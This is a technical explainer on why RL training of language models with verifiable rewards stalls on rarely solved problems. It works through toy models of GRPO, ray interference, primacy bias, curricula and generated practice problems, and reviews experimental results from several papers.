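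Solving the equation gives the time needed to reach 50% from a starting pass rate p₀:

T = 1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)

This time is about 13 units from a starting pass rate of 0.1, 108 from 0.01 and 1,013 from 0.001. For small p₀ the first term dominates, so learning takes nearly ten times as long when the starting pass rate is ten times lower. About half of the 1,013 units go to raising the pass rate from 0.001 to 0.002, a gain that almost no test would detect.

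The equation uses exact averages, so none of this comes from sampling error. With plain policy gradient, group size hardly affects the average update. Groups with no successes contribute nothing, but the occasional group with a success contributes enough to make up for them. Zero-success groups therefore make progress irregular but not slower on average.

This toy model differs from a language model in important ways. For any policy, the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the difference between two average directions in parameter space, one that makes correct rollouts more likely and one that makes wrong rollouts more likely. *Prompt replay* (2026) uses the standard approximation that the improvement from a small update is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. A language model's improvement on one problem is therefore roughly [p(1 − p)]² times the squared length of that difference.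 The toy model fixes this length at 1, but in a real network it varies from problem to problem, which may be one reason Duan found that the starting pass rate predicted gains so poorly among rarely solved problems. The toy model also ignores clipping and the other problems in the batch.

### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

With unlimited rollouts, the standard deviation that GRPO divides by is √(p(1 − p)), which is small when p is low, so the division makes the push stronger. In the toy model the speed becomes

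dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives this equation and solves it exactly. The time to reach 50% falls to about 5, 20 and 63 units from the same three starting points. Davis and Recht describe the change as a different objective: plain policy gradient maximizes the average of p over the training problems, while GRPO with unlimited rollouts maximizes the average of arcsin √p. Near zero, arcsin √p rises much more steeply than p, so GRPO gives more weight to gains on hard problems.

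With finite groups, most of this benefit disappears once p is well below 1/G. If p is 0.001 and G is 8, a success is nearly always the only one in its group. The rewards then match those expected from a problem with a pass rate of 1/8, so the successful rollout gets the same advantage, +2.65. Using the true mean of 0.001 and standard deviation of 0.032 would have given it about +31.6. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that whenever p is below 1/G, GRPO on average gives correct rollouts a smaller advantage than the true pass rate would justify, even after dividing by the group's standard deviation.

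Bay and Yearick show how large the effect is. They prove that a group with k successes out of G produces an update whose size is proportional to

√(k(G − k)) / G

When the success rate p is far below 1/G, where G is the number of rollouts per group, almost all of the update comes from groups with exactly one success (k = 1). These groups occur with probability of about Gp and produce an update of size √(G − 1)/G, so the average update size is about p√(G − 1). This is proportional to p, as in plain policy gradient, whereas with unlimited rollouts it would be proportional to √p.

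What remains is a constant factor. For groups of eight, dividing by the standard deviation makes the push on the hardest problems about 2.6 times as strong, whether p is 0.001 or 0.0001. It also makes the push at a pass rate of 50% about 1.9 times as strong, so the hardest problems gain little ground on the medium ones. Putting Bay and Yearick's exact average for groups of eight into the toy model gives the last column here:

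| Starting pass rate | Plain policy gradient | With division, unlimited rollouts | With division, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 108 | 20 | 44 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 63 | 387 |

The learning rate sets the time unit, so the growth down each column is more informative than the differences across a row. Lowering the starting success rate from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the climb about three times longer with unlimited rollouts and about nine times longer with groups of eight. The increase with groups of eight is almost the same as without the division.

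The division does help with moderately hard problems. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 problems, each with its own one-number policy and a starting pass rate drawn from Big-Math. They trained the policies for 150 steps with groups of eight. The hardest quarter of the problems reached an average pass rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. Most of that quarter probably started well above the lowest pass rates, since Llama-3.1-8B had failed all 64 rollouts on only 4% of the problems in Big-Math.

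In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, problems that started at a pass rate of around 38% rose to about 74%. In the time the toy model takes to make the same climb, it raises a pass rate of 1% to 1.1% with groups of eight, or to 1.4% with unlimited rollouts. The paper's measured gain for problems that started at about 1% was 0.6 points, which is still small but somewhat larger than the toy model predicts. Updates from other problems could account for the difference, as could the toy model's many simplifications.

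### When one rollout decides the update

At a pass rate of 0.01 with groups of eight samples, about twelve groups in thirteen produce no gradient, and the remaining one produces a gradient about thirteen times the average size. The essay *bits per sample* describes this training signal as alternating between almost nothing and giant spikes.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues measure this with a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the average gradient divided by the variance of the gradient estimate. In the two-outcome model with plain policy gradient, the ratio is about Gp when p is small, which is simply the expected number of successes in the group. It is 0.08 for a pass rate of 0.01 and eight rollouts, and 0.64 for 64 rollouts. For policies in general, they derive an upper limit of 4Gp(1 − p) for pass rates below one quarter, or 0.32 for the same group of eight. (A notice on the preprint,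 dated September 2025, warns that its results may change because of an issue under investigation. The two-outcome calculation doesn't depend on them.)

A ratio below 1 means chance contributes more to a single update than the average signal does. A low learning rate lets the noise average out over many updates, but also slows progress.

Long problems make this much worse. If a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes all 50 in about 0.5% of attempts. *h1* (2025) proves that, in a simplified model of such tasks, both the success rate and the signal-to-noise ratio shrink exponentially with the number of steps. Keeping the ratio constant would therefore take exponentially more rollouts.

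The direction of the update is noisy as well. When only one rollout in a group succeeds, the update moves the policy toward that rollout and away from the average failure. That rollout may contain the idea that solved the problem, but it also contains a choice of notation, some detours and perhaps a mistake that happened not to matter. These accidental features would partly average out if several rollouts had succeeded.

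The one success may also be a fluke. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves that GRPO favors correct reasoning if correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does. This condition is mild, but the guarantee holds only on average. Suppose that one rollout in 500 reaches the right answer through correct reasoning and another one in 500 reaches it by a lucky guess. Half the successes would then reinforce bad reasoning, and if a problem produced only two or three successes during training, all of them could easily be lucky guesses.

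A faulty checker has a similar effect. If it passes 1% of wrong answers and the true pass rate is 0.1%, about ten wrong answers pass for every correct one. Rad and colleagues show that, in their model, training still moves in the right direction as long as the checker passes correct answers more often than wrong ones. They saw the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards. But errors slow learning, especially when success is rare. By their formula, a checker that passes 1% of wrong answers makes average progress more than three times slower when the pass rate is 0.1%, but hardly affects it when the pass rate is 50%.

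### How much one result can reveal

Information theory gives another way to see why rare success teaches so little. The average information in one pass-or-fail result, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The result of a rollout carries 1 bit of information when the pass rate is 50%, about 0.47 bits at 10%, about 0.08 at 1% and about 0.01 at 0.1%. Sixty-four rollouts at a 1% pass rate therefore provide at most about 5 bits, fewer than the 8 bits from eight rollouts at 50%.

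The average hides a large difference between successes and failures. At a pass rate of 1%, a success provides about 6.6 bits, while a failure provides about 0.015 because the model was almost certain to fail. Most of the computation therefore goes to attempts that provide almost no information. *Bits per sample* compares this with supervised learning, which shows the model the right answer every time. When the answer is a single token, every example provides the full 6.6 bits.

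These figures are upper limits on how much information the reward can provide, and they don't measure how useful that information is. In defense of reinforcement learning, *Bits per sample* argues that bits about how to do a valuable task may be worth more than bits about what internet text looks like. Like the reward itself, the calculation is based only on a rollout's final score.

Zhu and colleagues reach the same optimum, a pass rate of 50%, by counting the pairs of one success and one failure that the algorithm can compare within a group. A group of eight rollouts has 7 such pairs if one succeeds and 16, the maximum, if four do.

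### Why nearly solved problems stall too

All of these formulas give the same result if p and 1 − p are swapped, so a policy that rarely fails also has little to learn from. At a pass rate of 99%, a group of eight has a 92% chance of containing no failure, and one result again carries about 0.08 bits.

Kim and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They selected 2,147 MATH problems that the model had solved in 121 to 127 of 128 rollouts. They then trained it on those problems with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose only from 40.6% to 40.7%. Training it instead on 2,147 problems that it solved about half the time raised the average to 44.0%. Those problems came from a harder collection, though, so the larger gain may have other causes.

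In a second comparison on the same nearly solved problems, Kim and colleagues had the model continue from the opening of one of its own failed attempts, cut off at a point from which it succeeded about half the time. Average accuracy then reached 44.5%. The questions and answer keys had not changed, so the model could still learn from these problems once it failed often enough. Practice at recovering from a bad start may also have contributed to the gain.

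Stalling matters much more on problems the model rarely solves than on problems it almost always solves. A problem with a 1% pass rate has 99 percentage points left to gain, while one with a 99% pass rate has only one.

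## Whether training on easier problems helps with harder ones

Every problem in a training run changes the same weights, so practice on one problem can raise or lower the model's pass rate on another. This matters most for hard problems, because their own rollouts rarely succeed and most of the change in their pass rates comes from training on the rest of the batch. Experiments with easier problems have had mixed results. Adding them made Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, worse at a set of hard competition problems. On a graph puzzle, adding easier versions took the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from no successes to solving most of the puzzles. The result seems to depend mainly on whether the easier problems train a procedure that also works on the harder ones.

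### How practice on one problem spills over to another

The two-outcome model of the previous section extends naturally to two problems that share weights. Let the easy problem have pass rate p_e and the hard one p_h, and let c measure how well their updates line up. If c is 1, a change that helps one problem helps the other equally. If c is 0, the problems don't affect each other, and if it is negative, progress on one sets the other back. Under plain policy gradient, the hard problem's logit z_h then moves at the rate

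dz_h/dt = p_h(1 − p_h) + c × p_e(1 − p_e)

The first term comes from the hard problem's own rollouts, and the second comes from training on the easy problem. With pass rates of 0.1% and 30%, the first term is about 0.001 and the second is 0.21 times the overlap c. An overlap of just 0.01 therefore triples the rate of improvement on the hard problem, while an overlap of −0.01 makes performance on it slowly decline.

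The spillover fades as the model masters the easy problem, but its effect lasts. As the easy problem's pass rate climbs from 30% to 99%, its logit rises by about 5.4, which shifts the hard problem's logit by about 5.4c. The odds of solving the hard problem triple if c = 0.2 and fall to a third if c = −0.2. The time needed to learn a hard problem is roughly proportional to 1/p_h, so learning it would take about a third as long in the first case and three times as long in the second. Spillovers from many easy problems add up.

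In a real network, c differs for every pair of problems and changes during training. The arithmetic shows only that a hard problem is very sensitive to c, in either direction.

### Ray interference

Ray interference is the tendency of on-policy reinforcement learning to keep improving on problems where the policy already earns reward, which hinders learning on problems where it earns none. It requires the policy to use shared weights across problems, since otherwise training on one problem couldn't affect another. It also requires the policy to generate its own training data, because a low pass rate then means a weak training signal. A model that imitates worked solutions can get as many examples from a problem it never solves as from any other.

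In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on easy problems helps Qwen3-4B-Instruct learn hard ones. The hard set was 256 mathematics problems that the model had failed in all 128 rollouts, with a limit of 32,000 tokens. They trained the model on these problems alone or together with 256 easy ones that it solved about 30% of the time, and measured pass@32 on the hard problems during training. The mixed run scored higher at first but then levelled off, while the run on hard problems alone kept improving and overtook it. When the easy problems were replaced with ones the model solved about 60% of the time, it solved even fewer of the hard problems.

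A further run mixed the hard problems with about 1,000 easy ones. The final scores, in percent, include two competitions outside the training data, AIME 2025 and the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), which is usually harder:

| Training problems | Hard set, pass rate | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME, pass rate | HMMT, pass rate | HMMT, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 | 53.0 |
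| 256 hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 | 63.8 |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 37.2 | 62.8 |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 | 60.1 |

Although the model had failed each of these hard problems 128 times, its average pass rate on them was 0.57% in the new test. A problem with that pass rate produces 128 straight failures about half the time. Many of the problems were therefore very hard for the model but still solvable. At 0.57%, about one in 22 groups of eight rollouts contains a success, so the model could learn from the hard problems alone, and training on easy problems could interfere with that learning.

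When the number of easy problems grew from 256 to about 1,000, the pass rate on the hard set fell from 8.2% to 2.2%, but pass@16 hardly changed. If every hard problem had a pass rate of 2.2%, pass@16 would be about 30%, close to the measured 25.1%. So the model trained with more easy problems could still solve about as many hard problems occasionally, but hardly any reliably.

Mixing in easy problems may have hurt partly because it diluted the hard ones. Hard problems made up half of the smaller mixture and a fifth of the larger one, so at an equal number of training steps, each would get fewer rollouts than in the run on hard problems alone. This would slow progress on the hard set, but it wouldn't by itself explain why the curve flattened after a faster start. The early lead may have come about because easy problems quickly teach something generally useful, such as finishing within the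 token limit, before the model starts to specialize in them.

The hard-set scores also come from the same problems the model trained on. Training on hard problems alone raised the pass rate by 13 points there, but by only about 1.5 points on AIME and 2 on HMMT, so some of the 13-point gain is probably specific to those 256 problems. Including easy problems added 8 to 12 points on AIME and about 6 on HMMT compared with training on hard problems alone. The exception was pass@16 on HMMT, which fell slightly as the share of easy problems grew. The mixture that Qu and colleagues count as a failure is therefore the better choice for raising average scores on these competitions.

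To isolate the effect, Qu and colleagues also trained the model on just two problems, one hard and one easy. They compared a related easy problem with an unrelated one of matched difficulty, judging relatedness by numerical representations of the meaning of each problem's text. With the hard problem alone, the model got no reward until it first solved the problem by luck, and then it learned quickly. Adding the unrelated easy problem made learning the hard one much slower. The effect of the related problem is less clear because the paper's main text and graph caption disagree. According to the main text, the model learned slightly faster than with the hard problem alone, but according to the caption, it took many more steps.

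The experiment shows that interference can occur, but one pair of problems can't show how common it is. The timing of a lucky first success also varies a lot between runs. If resampling didn't cause all the falls to zero successes in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, interference may have caused the rest.

### Primacy bias

A related explanation concerns what the model learned before reinforcement learning began. Primacy bias is a neural network's tendency to rely too heavily on what it learned first, which makes later learning harder. Noukhovitch loosely connects it with the Matthew Effect, in which easy problems gain most, calling the effect "a Primacy Bias, sort of". Primacy bias is a possible cause of this pattern in the gains, rather than the pattern itself.

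It is hard to rerun a language model's pretraining to test this, so *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* begins with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The researchers first trained the network on labelled images in which the frequency of the i-th most common digit was proportional to i^(−β). With β = 1.2, the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest. They then trained the network with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for naming the right digit.

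Reinforcement learning on the pretrained network reduced coverage when the training data was mostly common digits or included all digits equally. Training on mostly rare digits increased coverage at first, then reduced it as the network forgot the common ones. Coverage did not shrink when reinforcement learning started from random weights, which suggests that pretraining caused the drop. The more uneven the pretraining had been, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits.

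The digit experiment is clean, but it leaves out the main obstacle for language models, which is rare success. A network that guesses among ten digits is right 10% of the time, while a language model may never produce a correct proof strategy. The experiment therefore shows that old learning can interfere with new learning even when successes are common.

The researchers also trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on MATH problems for 512 steps, using the full set, only easy problems or only hard ones. They left out problems that a trained model never solved, so the "hard" problems were still within reach. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, pass@128 was 68.8% before training, 66.4% after training on easy problems, 67.9% after the full set and 69.9% after hard problems. Training on hard problems also gave the highest pass@128 of the three on two other test sets, although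 on one of them, Minerva, all three kinds of training lowered it. The gain of about one point on OlympiadBench is small and comes from a single comparison. Training only on easy problems had a more consistent effect, lowering pass@128 on all three test sets by 1.8 to 4.7 points.

The researchers then extended the training on hard problems to 2,048 steps. Pass@128 fell over all test problems but rose steadily on those the base model had never solved. The model was learning to solve new problems while forgetting how to solve old ones, and the overall average combined the two effects. Regression to the mean inflates any gain on problems chosen because the base model failed them, but a model trained on the full set gained much less on the same problems.

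Why would earlier learning persist so strongly? The researchers argue that reinforcement learning barely changes a model's internal representations and mostly adjusts how it uses them, which the theory of neural networks calls lazy training. If so, a linear approximation around the starting weights should predict the trained model's behavior:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

θ₀ stands for the starting weights and θ for the trained ones. The approximation worked well for four public models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. The KL divergence between the real and approximated predictions was between 0.04 and 0.13, where 0 means a perfect match. For two models trained to imitate worked solutions, the divergence was 12.7 and 17.9.

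These figures are consistent with primacy bias, but also with the simpler explanation that hard problems provide little training signal. Any model whose weights have moved only a short distance from where they started is easy to approximate linearly, and weak or rare updates would keep the weights close. Supervised training may also have moved the weights further because it used more data. The experiment with a randomly initialized network is better evidence that earlier learning causes harm, but there is no comparable control for a large language model.

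### How progress can pass from easier to harder problems

The case for training on easier problems begins with tasks whose long solutions consist of the same steps as short ones. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes such a task mathematically. The model gets a starting state and a list of L operations. It must find the final state by applying the operations in sequence, and it is rewarded only if that final state is correct. The model is a very small version of the transformer, the type of network used in most language models. It already knows how to perform each operation and has to learn only which one comes next.

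Huang and colleagues prove that policy gradient can learn this task when the length L is small. Beyond a critical length, the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small, so the model learns almost nothing from long problems alone. Imitating worked solutions avoids this because each intermediate state provides feedback.

Training on a mix of lengths also gets around the barrier. The model improves on short problems first, and what it learns raises its pass rate on slightly longer ones, which then provide the training signal for still longer ones. Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum, because the easy-to-hard order emerges without anyone scheduling it. Progress is steady if each length is only a modest multiple of the one before, but if the lengths are far apart, training goes through long plateaus separated by sudden jumps.

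A simpler calculation than theirs gives the idea. Suppose the model gets each step right with a fixed probability, independently of the others. If its pass rate on one length is p, its pass rate on problems R times as long is p^R:

| Pass rate on the shorter problems | Twice as long | 10 times as long | 100 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 95% | 90% | 60% | 0.6% |
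| 99% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

With a ratio of 2, the model already solves the longer problems 25% of the time when it solves the shorter ones 50% of the time, the rate at which the shorter ones give the strongest training signal. With a ratio of 100, the model must solve the short problems almost every time before it solves the long ones at a noticeable rate, and by then the short ones provide little signal. In the two-outcome model with plain policy gradient, raising the success rate on the short problems from 50% to 95% takes about 25 units of time, and raising it to 99% takes another 83. For most of that time, the success rate on the long problems would stay near zero, and then it would jump.

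Huang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models to multiply two N-digit numbers. When the training problems covered closely spaced values of N, the model learned to multiply small numbers first and moved steadily to larger ones. With only a few widely spaced values, the model got no reward on the harder problems for long periods, and then either improved suddenly or stayed stuck.

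The theory explains how training on easier problems can help with harder ones, but only under favorable assumptions. It assumes that problems of every length use the same skill, so c in the two-problem equation is always positive and the problems can't interfere with each other. It also assumes that a wrong sequence of operations almost never reaches the right final state, which rules out most lucky guesses. Neither condition is guaranteed for competition problems, where a geometry problem that the model solves 30% of the time may need different skills from a number theory problem that it never solves.

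### A puzzle that only easier versions unlocked

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested a case where the hard problems gave no signal. Their puzzle uses a star-shaped graph, with several branches leading out from a central node. The model sees a scrambled list of connections and must write out the path from the center to a given endpoint. In the hard version, the center has ten branches and each path has ten nodes, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved this version during training.

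Four reinforcement learning methods failed to change that:

- Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, had only zero-success groups.
- VinePPO scores each step of a solution by how much it changes the chance of success, which it estimates by completing the solution several times from before and after that step. All those attempts failed too, so every step scored zero.
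- Rewarding Progress makes similar estimates with a second model. Prakash and Buvanesh tried second models that solved the hard puzzle about 65% and 85% of the time. This gave many steps a nonzero score, but the model in training degenerated into repeating characters or words.
- A method that rewards at least one correct answer among several attempts became unstable, or stayed stable and learned nothing.

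The researchers used their own implementations of several of these methods. All four methods learned a small version of the puzzle, with three branches and three nodes per path, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training. This makes simple coding errors less likely.

Mixing in an equal number of medium puzzles, with five branches and five nodes per path, solved the problem without any change to Dr. GRPO. One of the second models mentioned above was trained on this mixture and reached about 85% on the hard puzzle. The other was trained only on medium puzzles and reached about 65%, so most of the improvement didn't require training on hard puzzles. Once the model could reliably search five branches, it could usually search ten, and it then solved enough hard puzzles to learn from them.

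Two other kinds of easy puzzle didn't help. When the easy graphs had two branches of five nodes, the model learned to explore just two branches and then answer, even on graphs with ten. When they had five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list of connections, and showed no sign of backtracking on harder graphs. In both cases the average training reward settled near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the mixture and failed the hard half.

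The easiest puzzles allow shortcuts that don't work on larger graphs. A measure of textual similarity would probably still rate all the puzzles as very similar, because they have the same rules and nearly the same wording. A useful practice problem has to be easy enough for the model to solve sometimes and hard enough that the shortcuts fail.

When Prakash and Buvanesh trained on equal parts of all four kinds, the model learned to solve all of them, including the hard ones. They recommend mixing difficulties in practice because for most tasks nobody knows in advance which easy problems will help. The shortcut-prone puzzles didn't prevent learning when the medium puzzles were present, but the experiment provides no evidence that the easiest ones helped, since the medium puzzles had been enough without them. It is also easier to include the right difficulty by accident with a puzzle of adjustable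 size than with a miscellaneous collection of mathematics problems.

### Why the results differ

The mathematics and graph experiments differ in more than their verdict on easy problems:

| Model and hard task | Hard problems alone | Easier problems added | Hard problems with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, competition mathematics | 13.6% | 256 other mathematics problems | 8.2% |
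| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, graph search | 0% | Medium graphs | About 85% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, graph search | 0% | Graphs that allow a shortcut | No successes |

The graph model earned no reward on the hard puzzles, so adding other puzzles could only raise that reward or leave it at zero. The mathematics model occasionally solved its hard problems and could improve on them without help, so adding easy problems could disrupt that learning. A test on problems the model never solves therefore can't detect ray interference, however strong it is.

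The larger difference is that medium and hard graphs call for the same search procedure, so each success on one is practice for the other, whereas Qu and colleagues selected their easy problems by pass rate alone. Two problems with the same pass rate can need different ideas, and getting better at algebra may not help with a combinatorics problem. Their two-problem experiment supports this explanation, since the unrelated easy problem did more harm than the equally easy related one.

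The gap in difficulty probably matters too. The mathematics mixtures combined problems with success rates of 30% or 60% and problems with rates well below 1%, with none in between. According to Huang and colleagues, such a gap produces a long plateau even when the problems share every skill, so the success rate might have jumped late in a longer run. Nobody has repeated the mathematics experiment with the gap filled in, so the effect of missing intermediate problems remains hard to separate from the effect of missing shared skills.

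Finally, the studies measure success on different problems. Prakash and Buvanesh tested their model on new hard graphs. Qu and colleagues' hard set was also training data, but they found that including easy problems in training improved their model's scores on new competition problems too. The choice of problems also matters in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, where Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's pass@128 rose on problems it had never solved but fell on the test set as a whole.

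### Ordering problems by their current pass rate

A curriculum is a choice or ordering of training problems by difficulty. The simplest kind sorts the problems from easy to hard before training and keeps that order throughout. This fails if the difficulty labels came from another model, or if the policy learns faster or slower than expected, so many newer methods track the policy's current pass rate instead.

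Foster and Foerster (2025), in *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability*, trained models with two algorithms, PPO and VinePPO, on two widely used sets of problems. They found that throughout training, the models solved many questions on every attempt or on none. Their method estimates each question's pass rate, p, as training proceeds and favors questions with high learnability, defined as p(1 − p).

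Such a curriculum changes as the policy improves. When practice on medium problems raises the success rate on a hard problem from 0.1% to 10%, the hard problem's learnability rises about 90-fold, and the method begins to select it. Until then, progress on the hard problem depends entirely on transfer from the problems being practiced. If the medium problems have nothing in common with it, the curriculum will never reach it. The method also has to keep testing the policy on problems it has set aside to detect when one becomes learnable.

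Plain policy gradient already does some of this sorting, because the update from each problem is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's pass rate on that problem. This is why the curriculum in Huang and colleagues' theory needs no schedule, and why the graph model could learn from an unsorted mixture. Choosing problems by pass rate mainly saves computation on uninformative rollouts. If the training set has no problems of intermediate difficulty between those the model solves and those it doesn't, selection can't fill the gap, and someone has to write new problems.

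### Making practice problems from unsolved ones

The obvious approach is to give a strong model a hard problem and ask for variations, then keep the ones that the policy sometimes solves. Lu and colleagues found that this produced many shallow rewrites, with the same problem in a new setting or with new numbers. Their own method, MagicBeanStalk, takes the hard problem apart before building new ones. It uses several strong "teacher" models and a ranked pool of "student" models that includes the policy:

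1. Teachers attempt each hard problem, called a seed, until one of them reaches the known answer. The method discards seeds that no teacher solves.
2. A teacher lists the skills that the solution needs and writes up to three easier subproblems that together teach them. Each subproblem has to stand on its own, and a teacher must solve it correctly.
3. A student that failed the parent problem in all eight attempts tries it again, with the subproblems and their solutions in its prompt as worked examples. If no student improves, the teacher tries a different breakdown, up to three times, and the method drops the problem if all of them fail.
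4. Each subproblem goes through the same process, down to three levels. The result is a tree with the seed at the top and the simplest subproblems at the bottom.
5. A teacher writes new, harder versions of the simplest subproblems, then combines them into new parent problems, level by level, following the structure of the original tree.
6. The method keeps a finished problem if the policy solves it in one to seven of eight rollouts and at least one correct rollout ends within the token limit.

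For example, a seed problem might be to count the whole numbers below some limit that satisfy one condition on their remainders and another on their digits. One subproblem might involve only the remainders and another only the digits. The method would generate new problems about each, then combine them into a problem that requires both skills but has different conditions from the seed's. The policy then trains on this new problem with ordinary reinforcement learning.

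The test in step 3 addresses the weakness that the graph experiments exposed. An easy problem that permits a shortcut shouldn't help a student solve the parent, so the method would tend to reject it. In a preliminary experiment, Lu and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b one worked subproblem as an example for each of 98 seeds it had never solved in eight rollouts. It then solved 78 of the seeds at least once, and its average pass rate rose to 46.9%. Regression to the mean can explain only a small part of this. However, the subproblems came from teachers that had access to the seeds' solutions. The researchers checked that the examples did not reveal those solutions, but an example can still indicate which approach to take.

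MagicBeanStalk produced at least one usable problem for 74.7% of seeds that the model had never solved, compared with 43.8% when a teacher wrote variations directly. To compare the quality of the problems, Lu and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b on equal amounts of material from the same group of seeds, including some it could already sometimes solve. Its average score on eight mathematics benchmarks rose from 61.2% to 63.9% with direct variations, 65.3% with the seeds themselves and 69.2% with MagicBeanStalk problems. Direct variations therefore helped slightly less than the original seeds, so a suitable pass rate isn't enough to make a new problem useful.

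The full training run raised the same model to 69.8% at a limit of 16,000 tokens. Unlike the smaller gain from existing problems, this gain persisted at a limit of 32,000 tokens, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to write shorter solutions. DeepSeek v4 Flash, trained on the same problems, improved from 72.4% to 77.9%.

The method also worked outside mathematics. It produced more than 14,000 new finance questions from 340 written by experts, and training on the new questions raised the pass rate of Qwen3-4B by 6.9 points on one finance benchmark and 2.4 on another.

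MagicBeanStalk relies on models that can already solve the seeds. The policy never imitates their solutions, but these models choose the skills and produce the breakdown and the answer keys. Some of the keys are wrong, as the earlier check of 150 generated problems suggested. The method is therefore good at bringing a model closer to its teachers, but it cannot use a problem that none of them can solve.

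In formal mathematics, a model can train on new problems without an answer key, because a proof checker can verify its solutions. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in the formal language Lean, generated variations of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems and trained on them during the contest, returning to the originals as it improved. It solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved, and took up to three days on some of them.

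## Problems that stay unsolved even when correct answers are sampled

In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) found that small models barely improved on many hard problems, even though they had sometimes solved them during training. Extra successes didn't help much. This conflicts with the usual explanation of the stall, in which easier practice problems help by making successes appear on harder ones, and learning then follows. The researchers concluded that the models represent these problems badly, but this is less secure than the finding because many of the "successes" rested on faulty reasoning.

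### Which problems count as unlearnable

Chen and colleagues call a problem hard if the model solves it less than 10% of the time before training. They call a hard problem "unlearnable" if the model produces at least one correct rollout for it during training but still solves it less than 10% of the time once accuracy on separate validation problems has stopped rising. They estimated the final pass rate from 32 rollouts. They trained each model three times and counted a problem as learnable or unlearnable only if all three runs agreed.

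| Model | Training problems | Unlearnable | Learnable | No success in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MATH, difficulty levels 1–4 of 5 | 30.2% | 25.6% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH, levels 3–5 | 21.9% | 31.6% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | DeepScaleR, about 40,000 problems | 16.7% | 14.2% | 47.2% |

The percentages are shares of the initially hard problems. The remaining 9 to 22% switched between learnable and unlearnable from run to run.

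Chakma and colleagues found that performance on these problems does improve slowly and that the set of problems labelled "unlearnable" is unstable, so the label is too strong. In longer runs, Chen and colleagues saw the reward on some of these problems jump while validation accuracy fell.

The threshold also hides progress, since a problem whose pass rate rises from 1% to 9% still counts as unlearnable. In the two-outcome model with groups of eight, a problem takes about 38 units of time to climb from 1% to 10%, but only 6 to climb from 10% to 50%. Some problems could therefore be labeled unlearnable only because they started with lower pass rates than the others.

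### Supplying more correct answers

To test this, Chen and colleagues trained on the same number of correct rollouts for every problem. They sampled 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8, then kept one correct rollout and seven incorrect ones. If the new batch had no correct rollout, they reused one from earlier in training, up to twice. They skipped a problem for that update if neither source had a correct rollout. Learnable problems now improved more slowly, as expected, because many of their correct rollouts were discarded, but they still improved much faster than the unlearnable ones.

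Two stronger interventions also failed. In one, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B only on unlearnable problems, with 64 rollouts per group and many passes through the data, and the average reward did not rise meaningfully. In the other, they dropped reinforcement learning and had the model imitate 800 correct responses from the larger Qwen2.5-7B (200 for unlearnable problems, 200 for learnable ones and 400 for easy ones). The model got better at the easy and learnable problems but not at the unlearnable ones.

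The imitation result is the hardest to reconcile with the usual explanation, because a model that copies worked solutions doesn't need to find them first. It suggests that the difficulty isn't specific to reinforcement learning. The half-billion-parameter model may be too small for these problems. Another possibility is that the 7-billion-parameter model, too, reached some of its answers by bad reasoning, which would make its solutions poor training data.

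Chakma and colleagues counted how often each problem produced a usable group, one with both successes and failures. Unlearnable problems averaged 2.1 usable groups each per training run, compared with 3.1 for learnable problems and 5.3 for easy ones. But 35 of the 156 unlearnable problems in this analysis had at least as many usable groups as the average learnable problem and still improved slowly. Two or three usable groups is very little practice, so luck probably had a large influence on individual cases.

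### Clipping, the KL penalty and interference

Chen and colleagues found no sign that clipping or the KL penalty in GRPO prevents learning on the unlearnable problems. If correct rollouts on these problems were especially improbable, clipping might cut off their updates, or the KL penalty might pull the policy back toward its starting point. But before training, the model gave correct rollouts similar probabilities in all three groups of problems, and clipping affected the groups about equally during training. Loosening the clipping limit or removing the KL penalty left the gap between learnable and unlearnable problems unchanged.

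Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't explain the gap either. Chakma and colleagues found that when an unlearnable problem produced a usable group, this division made its update about 17% stronger than an easy problem's.

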